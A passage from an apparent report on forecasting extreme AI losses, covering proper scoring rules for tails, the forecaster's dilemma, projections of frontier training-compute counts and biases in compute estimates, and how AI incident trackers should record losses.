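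Perrier's theorem links the chance of a very large loss to the chance of crossing c*. The proof assumes that the jump grows without limit as c approaches c* from above, so the largest losses occur just past the threshold. Suppose the loss is 1/(c − c*). It exceeds y only if c is above c* by less than 1/y. If c is about equally likely to take any value in that region, the chance of a loss greater than y is proportional to 1/y, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. An ordinary fluctuation in c can therefore produce losses with an infinite mean, and no losses of any size occur until c first crosses the threshold.

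The published theorem reverses this condition. Under it, the loss exceeds y exactly when c is past c* by more than a small distance that shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of a loss above y would then approach the chance of crossing c* at all, and every crossing would bring an unlimited loss.

Perrier's worked example, a type of change called a fold, doesn't fit the assumption either. The distance to its new state is proportional to the square root of c − c*, so it is zero at the threshold and grows gradually beyond it. If the loss is the square of that distance, it is proportional to c − c*, and its tail is only as heavy as c's. A small overshoot would then cause a small loss, so someone watching small losses would get some warning.

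The model contains no data, and Perrier does not say what c would be for a real AI system. If such a threshold exists, a system far below it and a system just below it would both have no failures on record, and we could distinguish them only by measuring c. Perrier recommends identifying quantities like c and keeping them well away from their critical values.

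## Whether any score can identify a good forecaster of extremes

If people can't tell from small failures how likely a large one is, they have to decide whose forecast to trust. Choosing the forecaster with the best past scores is unreliable for extreme events, because some common scoring methods favour the wrong forecaster and the sound ones need far more outcomes than are available for AI.

### Squared error and absolute error

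Suppose each forecaster gives a single number x for a quantity that turns out to be y. The best x to give is the mean of their distribution if the score is squared error, (x − y)², and the median if it is absolute error, |x − y|. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that the score has to match the quantity requested, since a forecaster asked only for "a forecast" can't know whether to give the mean or the median.

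Neither works well with a heavy tail. The median ignores the size of the largest events. It is nearly the same for Pareto distributions with α = 3 and α = 1.1, so absolute error gives a forecaster almost no reason to find out which tail is right.

Squared error depends on the tail, but it takes a long time for the forecaster who is right about the mean to get the better score. At α = 1.1, the mean is 11, while a typical sample of 100 events averages about 4. If one forecaster says 11 and another says 4, the first scores better only when the sample average exceeds 7.5, the midpoint. Most samples of 100 events average less than that, so the forecaster who is right about the mean usually gets the worse score. A single event of size 1,000 would cancel the lead the other had built up over about 280 ordinary events. When α is 2 or less, the expected squared error is infinite for every forecast,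 and when α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean to forecast.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. Lerch and colleagues use a simulation to show why this is a bad way to judge forecasters. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part and gave it as the forecast. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5. A third always forecast zero, the long-run average.

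| Mean absolute error | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores best on the largest 5% of outcomes, despite scoring by far the worst over all outcomes. Those largest outcomes averaged about 2.06, and only a third of that came from the predictable part. The rest was chance, which nobody could have forecast. The ideal forecaster therefore predicted about 0.69 on average, which was 1.4 too low, while the extremist predicted 3.19, which was 1.1 too high. The effect disappears when forecasters can predict most of the variation, but few people would say that forecasters can do this for AI disasters.

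Asking for probabilities doesn't help if forecasters are still judged on cases selected by their outcome. In the simulation, the extremist also won on the largest outcomes under two proper scoring rules. Selecting cases this way makes any proper rule improper. If a forecaster believes in a density g(y) and the judge gives outcome y a weight of w(y), the forecaster expects the best score from stating a density proportional to w(y) × g(y), so a forecaster judged only on disasters does best by always predicting one.

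Judging forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred has had serious consequences for forecasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Judging forecasts this way can also mislead professionals. When Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American inflation using only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four appeared to forecast the current quarter less accurately than a quarter a year ahead.

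Suppose an AI disaster has a 5% chance each year and happens once in twenty years. One forecaster says 5% every year and another says 50%. In the year of the disaster, their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.25 (lower is better), so the second forecaster looks far better. Over all twenty years, their average scores are 0.0475 and 0.25, so the first does better. Judging whether to believe someone who warned about a particular AI model therefore also requires their forecasts for all the models that caused no disaster. Scoring only the quiet years would be just as misleading, because it would favor whoever gave the lowest probabilities.

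Selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome still lets forecasters manipulate the comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that will close the second of its two rain forecasting systems unless that system forecasts heavy rain better than the first. If the agency counts only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, the second system's developers do best by always forecasting the average rainfall of such hours, even under a clear sky. If it counts only hours when the first system forecasts at least 20 mm, the first system's developers can prevent any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

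### The CRPS and its weighted form

The sound alternative is to ask for a whole distribution and score every case. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is no larger than z. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y was no larger than z and 0 otherwise. The squared bracket is the Brier score at the cut-off z.

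To emphasise extremes, one can give the cut-offs different weights:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

A common choice sets w(z) to 1 above some level and 0 below it. The score remains proper because the weight applies to cut-offs and every case still counts. A forecaster who puts a high probability on extremes is penalized whenever none happens. In the simulation above, this weighting ranked the ideal forecaster first again and the extremist last.

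In an invented example, losses start at $1 million. Forecaster A thinks a loss exceeds $z million with probability 1/z, and forecaster B thinks the probability is 1/z². A therefore expects one loss in ten to exceed $10 million, and B expects one in a hundred.

Suppose the next loss is $50 million and we count only cut-offs above $10 million. A gave the loss a probability of 1/z of exceeding a cut-off of z million dollars. The loss exceeded every cut-off from 10 to 50, so A's penalty over that range is the integral of (1 − 1/z)², or 36.86. Above 50, the penalty is the integral of (1/z)², or 0.02. A's total score is 36.88, and B's, calculated the same way, is 39.84.

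| Score (lower is better) | A, $1.5 million loss | B, $1.5 million loss | A, $50 million loss | B, $50 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.69 | 0.17 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| CRPS, cut-offs above $10 million only | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| CRPS, cut-offs weighted by 1/z | 0.24 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Log score | 0.81 | 0.52 | 7.8 | 11.0 |

Forecaster A gave a loss above $50 million a 1 in 50 chance, and forecaster B gave it a 1 in 2,500 chance. For a loss of $50 million, B's CRPS is only 12% worse than A's. The CRPS is in millions of dollars, so most of it reflects the size of the loss, which is the same for both forecasters. The log score uses the probability density at the outcome. A's density at $50 million was 25 times B's, so their log scores differ by the natural logarithm of 25, or 3.2.

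The same feature makes the CRPS unreliable for the heaviest tails. Its expected value is finite only if the outcomes have a finite mean. Some estimates for wars and cyber losses put the tail index below 1, which makes the mean infinite, so the average score does not converge as outcomes accumulate. Weighting each cut-off z by 1/z makes the expected score finite for Pareto losses. Allen (2023) explains in *Weighted scoringRules*, a guide to software for these scores, that weighting the cut-offs is equivalent to transforming the outcomes and then applying the ordinary score. With a weight of 1/z, the transformation is the logarithm. However, a dollar of error then counts less for large losses than for small ones.

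### What weighting can't fix

Counting only the high cut-offs can fail to show who understands extremes. The $1.5 million loss gives A a penalty of 0.10 and B almost none. A stays behind until a large loss occurs, and draws level only if about one in every 30 losses is $50 million.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a bell curve with a forecast halfway between the bell curve and the true distribution. The halfway forecast is better on average under any proper score. They used weighted scores that counted only cut-offs above a chosen level. As they raised that level, tests based on these scores stopped identifying the better forecast and sometimes favoured the bell curve. When no outcome passes the level, the forecast with the lighter tail scores better whether or not it is right.

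The plain log score often did at least as well as the weighted scores. One reason comes from a theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. If one of two forecasts is true, the most powerful test of which one it is compares the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. The log score makes almost exactly that comparison, while weighting discards some of the evidence. Weighted scores can still help with interpretation, because a difference in them shows where two forecasts differ, but Allen notes that the choice of weights can change the ranking of two imperfect forecasters.

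A forecaster can also get a good average score while being very wrong about the tail. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for the expected CRPS when both the forecast and the truth are generalized Pareto distributions. Suppose the true shape parameter is 0.4 and the scale is 1. One forecaster halves both numbers, and another multiplies both by about 1.53. Both have an expected score of 1.18, compared with 1.04 for the true distribution. The true probability of an outcome above 100 is about 1 in 11,000, but the first forecaster puts it at 1 in 116 million and the second at about 1 in 430. The expected CRPS therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who understates this risk by a factor of more than 10,000 from one who overstates it 25-fold.

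For people who have to give a single number, Taggart splits squared error into parts that each cover a range of values. The part for values above a level a is

(y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊,

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. With a = 20 mm of rain, a forecast of 5 mm followed by 30 mm costs 100, and a forecast of 30 mm followed by 5 mm costs 400. A forecast of 5 mm followed by 10 mm costs nothing. Always forecasting heavy rain is therefore expensive, because the forecaster pays on every dry day. The best number to state is still the mean, so the method can't be manipulated in the way the agency's rules could. For the same reason, it inherits the trouble that squared error has with heavy tails. Taggart also gives versions for quantiles, such as the level that rainfall exceeds 1% of the time, and these are safer when the mean is unstable or infinite.

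### Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that there are some features of the tail that no score can assess.

Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some score makes its true value the unique best answer. The mean and the median are elicitable. The variance isn't elicitable on its own, but it is if the forecaster also reports the mean. The tail index isn't elicitable either, and under mild conditions, asking the forecaster for any finite number of other properties doesn't change that.

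This is because a mixture's tail index depends only on its heaviest-tailed component. If 99.9% of events come from a light-tailed distribution and 0.1% from a heavy-tailed one, the heavy-tailed one determines the far tail and therefore the index. As the heavy-tailed share rises from zero to one, the index jumps as soon as the share exceeds zero and then stays constant. But the expected difference in score between stating one index and stating the other changes gradually with the share. At some share that difference must be zero, and there the right and wrong answers score equally well.

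Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and F a forecast that mixes a small share λ of H into G. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when G is true. If F were true, a proper score would have to make F at least as good a forecast as G:

(1 − λ) S(F, G) + λ S(F, H) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G, G) + λ S(G, H).

Properness also means that S(F, H) is at least S(H, H). Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives

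S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. But F has the tail of H for any λ above zero. A forecaster can therefore be completely wrong about the tail and still have an expected score as close as we like to the best possible.

For instance, suppose G is a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and we mix in 0.1% of another with α = 0.7, an α close to the estimates for cyber losses. The expected log score gets worse by less than 0.002, but the mean goes from 1.5 to infinity, and the chance of an event above 1,000 rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 126,000.

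The theorem still allows a score to separate two particular forecasts. If A is right about the losses in the earlier example, the log score should put A ahead of B by two standard errors after about 43 losses. Much of that evidence comes from small losses, because A and B disagree about them too. Suppose instead that B agrees with A up to some loss size and switches to a tail index of 2 only above it.

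| Where the two forecasts start to differ | Losses needed |
|---|---|
| From the smallest loss, $1 million | 43 |
| Above $10 million | 460 |
| Above $1 billion | 46,000 |

So scores can test a forecaster's view of the tail if that view also implies something about ordinary losses. A forecaster who expects AI catastrophes to come from a cause that produces no small incidents is in the last row of the table, or worse. Brehmer and Strokorb add that the tail index is usually only a step towards estimating something else. Decision-makers mostly want a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and scores can assess these, at least when forecasters state both together. The probability of exceeding a fixed level is also elicitable, which is another reason to ask about levels.

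### Checking the tail by calibration

Using many scores at once doesn't avoid the theorem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove that if a set of scores always leaves a clear gap between the truth and every heavier-tailed forecast, it must also impose unlimited penalties when the truth has the heavier tail. People could use such a set to tell whether a tail is right or wrong, but not to rank two forecasters who are both somewhat wrong, which is what they usually need to do.

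They propose checking calibration in the tail instead, in two parts. The first is a check on frequency, which divides the number of outcomes above a high level t by the sum of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to passing t. If those probabilities add up to 10 but 15 outcomes pass t, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecaster has underestimated the frequency.

The second part concerns how far the outcomes go beyond t. For each outcome y above t, one calculates

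(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

the probability that the forecaster gave to a smaller outcome, given that t was passed. If the forecasts are right, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the $50 million loss and a level of $10 million, the value is 0.8 under A's forecast and 0.96 under B's. If many of B's values crowd towards 1, B's tail is too light.

Both parts are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how large disasters are and wrong about how often they happen, or the reverse. Insurers likewise separate frequency from severity. Scoring the two separately lets forecasters see what to correct, which they can't do from a single score.

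Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts in two ways, with a light-tailed logistic distribution and with the generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so choosing by CRPS alone would have selected it, but it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The extreme value version looked reliable at 5, 10 and 15 mm. It still failed some formal tests, including the one for severity at 5 mm, but its errors were far smaller than the logistic version's.

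Better models aren't necessarily well calibrated for extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple curves to neural networks, were all poorly calibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing poor tail calibration during training improved the forecasts of extreme winds but made the forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable.

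Tail calibration is of limited use for choosing between experts. A forecaster who repeats the long-run distribution every year can pass the check without giving any warning. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the check within groups of cases that share a known feature, such as the state of the atmosphere, but this leaves even fewer extremes in each group. It would take roughly 30 losses above $10 million to expose B with the severity check. For AI, it would be hard to find 30 such losses with a known size and a forecast made beforehand.

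### How many questions it takes

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest case. Suppose each event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. For a true probability p and a wrong forecast q, the expected difference in Brier scores is (p − q)² per question. Its standard deviation is 2|p − q| × √(p(1 − p)). The expected lead over n questions therefore reaches two standard errors when

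n = 16 p(1 − p) / (p − q)².

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, n is about 2,000. The log score needs about 1,100 questions, because it penalises the second forecaster more heavily for each event that happens. Even with that many questions, the chance of seeing a lead of two standard errors is only about 50%. If the probabilities are ten times smaller, the test takes about ten times as many questions.

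In smaller samples the worse forecaster often wins. Among 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no event happens, in which case 0.1% beats 1% under either score. With 200 questions, the Brier score picks the wrong forecaster 40% of the time and the log score 13% of the time. (The Brier score needs at least two events before it favours the right one.)

Exaggeration is much easier to detect than understatement. Against a forecaster who says 10% when the truth is 1%, the same calculation gives about 20 questions under the Brier score and 45 under the log score. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, but the asymmetry holds because every question that resolves without an event counts against someone who says 10%. Scoring every question therefore favours complacent forecasters for a long time, while public judgement after a disaster favours alarmists, so neither should decide whom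 to believe about AI.

These numbers also depend on the questions being independent. If 2,000 questions come in groups of 20 about the same AI model or company, and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much information as about 400 independent questions. A tournament with 50 independent questions a year would need 40 years to reach 2,000. After three years, 38 questions in FRI's tournament had answers, and not all of them were independent.

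### Weather forecasts of extremes

Meteorologists have enough data to use these tools. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison uses forecasts from 2020 for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain, although Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain. The forecasts have 702 starting times and cover 29,040 points on the globe, which gives about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for each variable and forecast length.

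Some earlier comparisons scored the models only where an extreme event happened, which exposes them to the forecaster's dilemma. Ordinary squared error would also be unfair, because developers often train AI weather models to minimise it. Biegert and colleagues therefore turned each model's single-valued forecasts into distributions, choosing those with the lowest CRPS such that a higher forecast never implies a lower distribution. They then applied the weighted CRPS to all cases, including those without an extreme event.

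The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. The ranking barely changed as the threshold rose, even to record-breaking levels.

The result is good evidence of how much information the forecasts contain, but less direct evidence of how well a user would do with them, because the researchers fitted the distributions to the same year they scored. The method therefore measures each model's potential after an ideal correction. The 20 million pairs are also far from independent, since a heatwave covers many neighbouring points for days. The data used as the truth came from the same source as the AI models' training data, although a check against another source gave broadly consistent results.

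AI incidents lack almost all the conditions that made this comparison possible. Weather services forecast for the same places every day, and each outcome is recorded in degrees or millimetres. For most AI incidents, nobody made a forecast beforehand or measured the harm afterwards. AI models also keep changing, whereas the physics of the atmosphere stays the same.

Questions about moderately rare harms, such as whether losses from a type of AI fraud will pass $10 million in a given quarter, could resolve often enough to reveal forecasters who are badly wrong at that level. Scores on these questions would be relevant to a $10 billion loss only if similar causes produce losses of both sizes, and the scores can't show whether they do.

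## Forecasting the largest AI training runs

A few very large training runs also account for most training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that notable models released in 2023 took about 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Google's Gemini Ultra accounted for 37% of that, and the models with at least a tenth of its compute accounted for 90%. Public attention focuses on these largest runs, as do laws such as the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

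Unlike the size of an earthquake or a war, the size of a training run is a developer's decision, limited by budget and the supply of chips. Developers also try to outdo each other, so the sizes of their runs aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### Records with and without growth

In a series without a trend, the nth value has a 1/n chance of being the largest so far, because each of the n values is equally likely to be the largest. This is true however heavy the tail is. If we count the first value as a record, we should expect about 2.9 records in ten years and only 5.2 in a hundred.

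In a growing series, records keep coming. Suppose the typical size of each year's largest run grows by a factor of g a year, and the scatter around that trend follows the Fréchet distribution (the limit type for the maxima of power-law quantities) with tail index α. The chance that a given year sets a record then settles at

1 − g^(−α),

and the median new record beats the old one by a factor of (g^α + 1)^(1/α). The table compares fivefold yearly growth with the tenth year of a series that doesn't grow.

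| Tail index of the scatter | Chance of a record, no growth | Median jump, no growth | Chance of a record, fivefold growth | Median jump, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1.3 times | 99% | 5 times |
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 times | 80% | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.5 times | 55% | 10 times |

When the trend is fivefold growth a year, the record also grows fivefold a year on average in every row of the table, but with wider scatter it jumps less often and by more. A year without a record is therefore only weak evidence that growth has slowed, as is a huge record that it has sped up. In Kumar and Manning's data, no model set a record in 2024. The largest that year, GPT-4o, used less compute than Gemini Ultra had in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about nine times as many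 as Gemini Ultra.

### How one large run tilts the line

People often estimate how fast the largest training runs are growing by fitting a straight line to the record-setting runs on a logarithmic scale. In an invented example, the trend is 3.2-fold growth per year, but the run in year 3 is about 13 times as large as the trend implies.

| Year | Largest run, as a power of ten | New record? |
|---|---|---|
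| 1 | 24.0 | yes |
| 2 | 24.5 | yes |
| 3 | 26.1 | yes |
| 4 | 25.5 | no |
| 5 | 26.0 | no |

A line through all five runs has the right slope and predicts a run of about 10^26.7 in year 6, close to the trend's 10^26.5. A line through the three record holders implies 11-fold yearly growth and predicts 10^29.1. The large run makes this line steeper and also keeps the two ordinary runs after it from setting records, so the line leaves out the runs that would have lowered it. Using every year's largest run avoids this error only if the outlier isn't at the end. If the same excess had come in year 5 instead, a line through all five runs would imply fivefold yearly growth.

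Similar growth rates across different groups of models are therefore reassuring. An earlier Epoch AI study found growth of four to five times a year for notable models overall, for the largest models and for models from leading companies. Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that growth for the largest language models had been fivefold a year since 2020. These results agree well, but they rely on overlapping data, and many of the data points are estimates.

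### Forecasts made in 2025

Kumar and Manning started from the total supply of compute for AI. One source implied growth of 6.3 times a year and another 3.4 times. They gave the second three times as much weight, which produced 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and that the largest run would usually take between 5% and 50% of the training total. Past patterns determined how they divided the compute among models of different sizes. A thousand simulations gave these medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

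| Models released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 3 (0–8) |

The table also contains a forecast of the largest run, because the largest run passes a threshold exactly when at least one model does. Kumar and Manning gave at least an even chance of some released model passing 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, and at most a 5% chance of one passing 10²⁸. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

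Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest run from investment, the price of computing and the length of training, and then places the other models below it according to the historical distribution. If the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP arrives in 2028. It arrives in 2027 in the report's "aggressive" scenario and in 2029 in its "conservative" one.

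Epoch AI's median projection for the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians for the same dates were 7, 24 and 47. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their early agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

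Epoch AI's list of models, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. This is already within Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch AI calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so that model may be below 10²⁶.

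Kumar and Manning also ran their model on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 actual counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but it is weaker than that, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years (2017 to 2023) and some intervals were very wide (36 to 128 for a count of 54). Epoch AI's test was stricter because it used only data from before a cut-off year. Across four compute levels, its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 models with a cut-off two years earlier and 8.5 with a cut-off five years earlier.

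### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Neither test could detect an error in the database itself, and on 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave a reason to suspect one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

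Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, pointed out that the word "most" in the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and, after the disclosure, roughly halved the number of chips the guess implied. The statement therefore lowers the count of models above 10²⁶ but gives little information about the largest run.

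Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and gives no number for eight. Where a developer publishes too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute for reference. When it tested this method on seven known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and five were too high. The worst overestimate, 4.6-fold, was for DeepSeek-v2. A model trained more efficiently than the reference models gets higher scores from the same compute, so this method will tend to overestimate its compute.

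Even unbiased errors would distort the top of the list. Suppose ten models each used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the estimates have independent lognormal errors, centred on the truth, that average a factor of 2.2. About two of the ten would appear to be above 10²⁶, although none is. The largest estimate would typically be about 1.7 × 10²⁶, more than three times the truth, because picking the largest estimate tends to pick a large overestimate.

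An overestimate that affects every model equally distorts a trend less than one that grows over time. If all estimates were three times too high, the growth rate would still be right, but at fivefold annual growth a forecaster would predict that each threshold would be crossed about eight months too early. If the overestimate instead rose from nothing to threefold over three years, true growth of 3.5 times a year would look like fivefold growth. Better algorithms could cause this if the reference models were old, which is why Epoch AI declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

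Applying the same discount to other developers, such as OpenAI or Google, would be a guess. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their figures.

The disclosure also weakens forecasts that derive the size of runs from total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its yearly rate of spending rose about 90-fold, yet most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶. Companies also spend compute on experiments and on running models for customers, so the largest run's share of the total can change.

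### Choosing what to forecast

Besides the size of the largest run and the number of models above a fixed compute threshold, forecasters can predict how many models fall within a set factor of the largest run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run in each year from 2025 to 2028. General growth in compute raises the largest run and the others together, so it doesn't change this count.

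The 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate show how each quantity responds to trouble in the data:

| | As listed | Without Grok-3 | All estimates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Models above 10²⁶ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Models at or above 10²⁵ | 25 | 24 | 16 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the leader | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The number of models trained with close to as much compute as the largest run doesn't change if every estimate is wrong by the same factor, but it triples if one model is removed. Removing one model barely changes the number above 10²⁵ FLOP, but halving the estimates cuts that number by a third, because many models are just above the threshold. The size of the largest run is sensitive both to removing one model and to an error shared by all the estimates.

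The expected number of models near the leader barely changes over several years, which makes it the most stable count for long-range planning. Its forecast is less certain, however. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for this count in 2028 runs from 7 to 35, a fivefold range, compared with about threefold for the number of models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Over a year or two, the safest choice is the number of models above a fixed compute threshold well below the leader, provided that most of the compute figures near the threshold come from developers.

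Forecasters should give a probability distribution for the base-10 logarithm of the largest run's size, which can then be graded with the log score or the CRPS. On that scale, an error of a factor of ten is penalized the same whether the run is large or small. The question should be about each year's largest new run rather than the largest run to date, since one outlier could otherwise decide the answer for several years.

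For counts of models above a compute threshold, the CRPS scores forecasts of the number of new models each year. Cumulative totals include earlier years' models, so scoring them every year would count one good or bad guess several times. When forecasters publish only an interval, a proper alternative adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing, which for a 90% interval is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 would score 26 if the count were 24, and 66 if it were 10. Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 can't be scored this way because it comes from two scenarios without stated probabilities.

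The CRPS also suits the number of training runs close in size to the largest, but forecasters should give the expected size of the largest run too. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a low count came from an unexpectedly large leading run or from fewer competitors.

All of these questions need a rule about what counts. Anthropic's charts include three internal models it had not released, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so the largest run and the largest released model may differ. The numerical format also matters, since Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The rule should also name the database and date used to settle the answer. If a developer later discloses the true figure, organisers can score the forecasts again and report both results, which would separate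 skill at predicting training runs from skill at predicting Epoch AI's estimates.

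## What incident trackers should record and publish

An incident tracker has to collect most of the data needed for statistical analysis within weeks of the event. After that, the harm becomes hard to reconstruct, because companies delete logs, settle claims in private and forget how many people were using the system. It is much harder to reconstruct than the size of a training run, which Epoch AI can correct in its database even if the developer discloses the true figure years later.

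### An invented five-year record

Suppose a regulator tracks incidents in which AI agents lose money for the firms that use them. It learns of every incident that costs at least $100,000 and knows how many tasks the agents perform. In five years it records 60 incidents.

| Year | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per billion tasks | Losses | Losses without the largest incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
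| 1 | 2 billion | 6 | 3.0 | $7 million | $7 million |
| 2 | 3.2 billion | 8 | 2.5 | $33 million | $33 million |
| 3 | 5 billion | 11 | 2.2 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 4 | 8 billion | 15 | 1.9 | $889 million | $29 million |
| 5 | 12.5 billion | 20 | 1.6 | $61 million | $61 million |

In year 4, a faulty update to one model made agents at 4,000 firms pay the wrong accounts. The firms lost about $215,000 each and $860 million in all, which is 86% of the five-year total. Each of the other 59 incidents affected a single firm.

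| | All 60 incidents | Without the largest | Each firm counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 60 | 59 | 4,059 |
| Median loss | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Average loss | $16.7 million | $2.4 million | $0.25 million |
| Total loss | $1,000 million | $140 million | $1,000 million |
| Largest loss | $860 million | $47 million | $47 million |
| Yearly rate above $100,000 | 12 | 11.8 | 812 |
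| Yearly rate above $1 million | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Yearly rate above $10 million | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yearly rate above $100 million | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail index | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2.4 |

Removing the largest incident hardly changes the median or the rates above the two lower levels, so the regulator can rely on them, but it cuts the total and the average by 86%. Losses per billion tasks rose from $4.9 million in the first three years to $46 million in the last two, but without the largest incident they fell slightly, to $4.4 million. The regulator therefore can't tell whether the agents are becoming more costly per task. The number of incidents per task fell with or without the largest incident, although chance could explain the fall. At a constant rate per task, the yearly counts would have been about 4, 6, 10, 16 and 24.

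The tail index is also about 0.6 with or without the largest incident, meaning that each tenfold increase in the loss threshold leaves about a quarter of the incidents. A power law fitted to the other 59 still implies a loss above $100 million about once in eight years. Leaving out the largest incident only tests which conclusions depend on it. The $140 million that remains is not a better estimate of the harm, because the $860 million loss happened and the rest of the record suggests that another like it will follow.

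The rate of incidents above $100 million is estimated from one event. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about once in 200 years to about once a year, and better records can narrow it only by covering more years or more AI use.

### One fault at thousands of firms

In the last column of the table, the regulator counts each firm's loss as its own incident. The worst event disappears from the severity figures and becomes a surge in the number of small incidents. The tail index rises to 2.4, so an insurer reading this version would think pooling the losses was safe.

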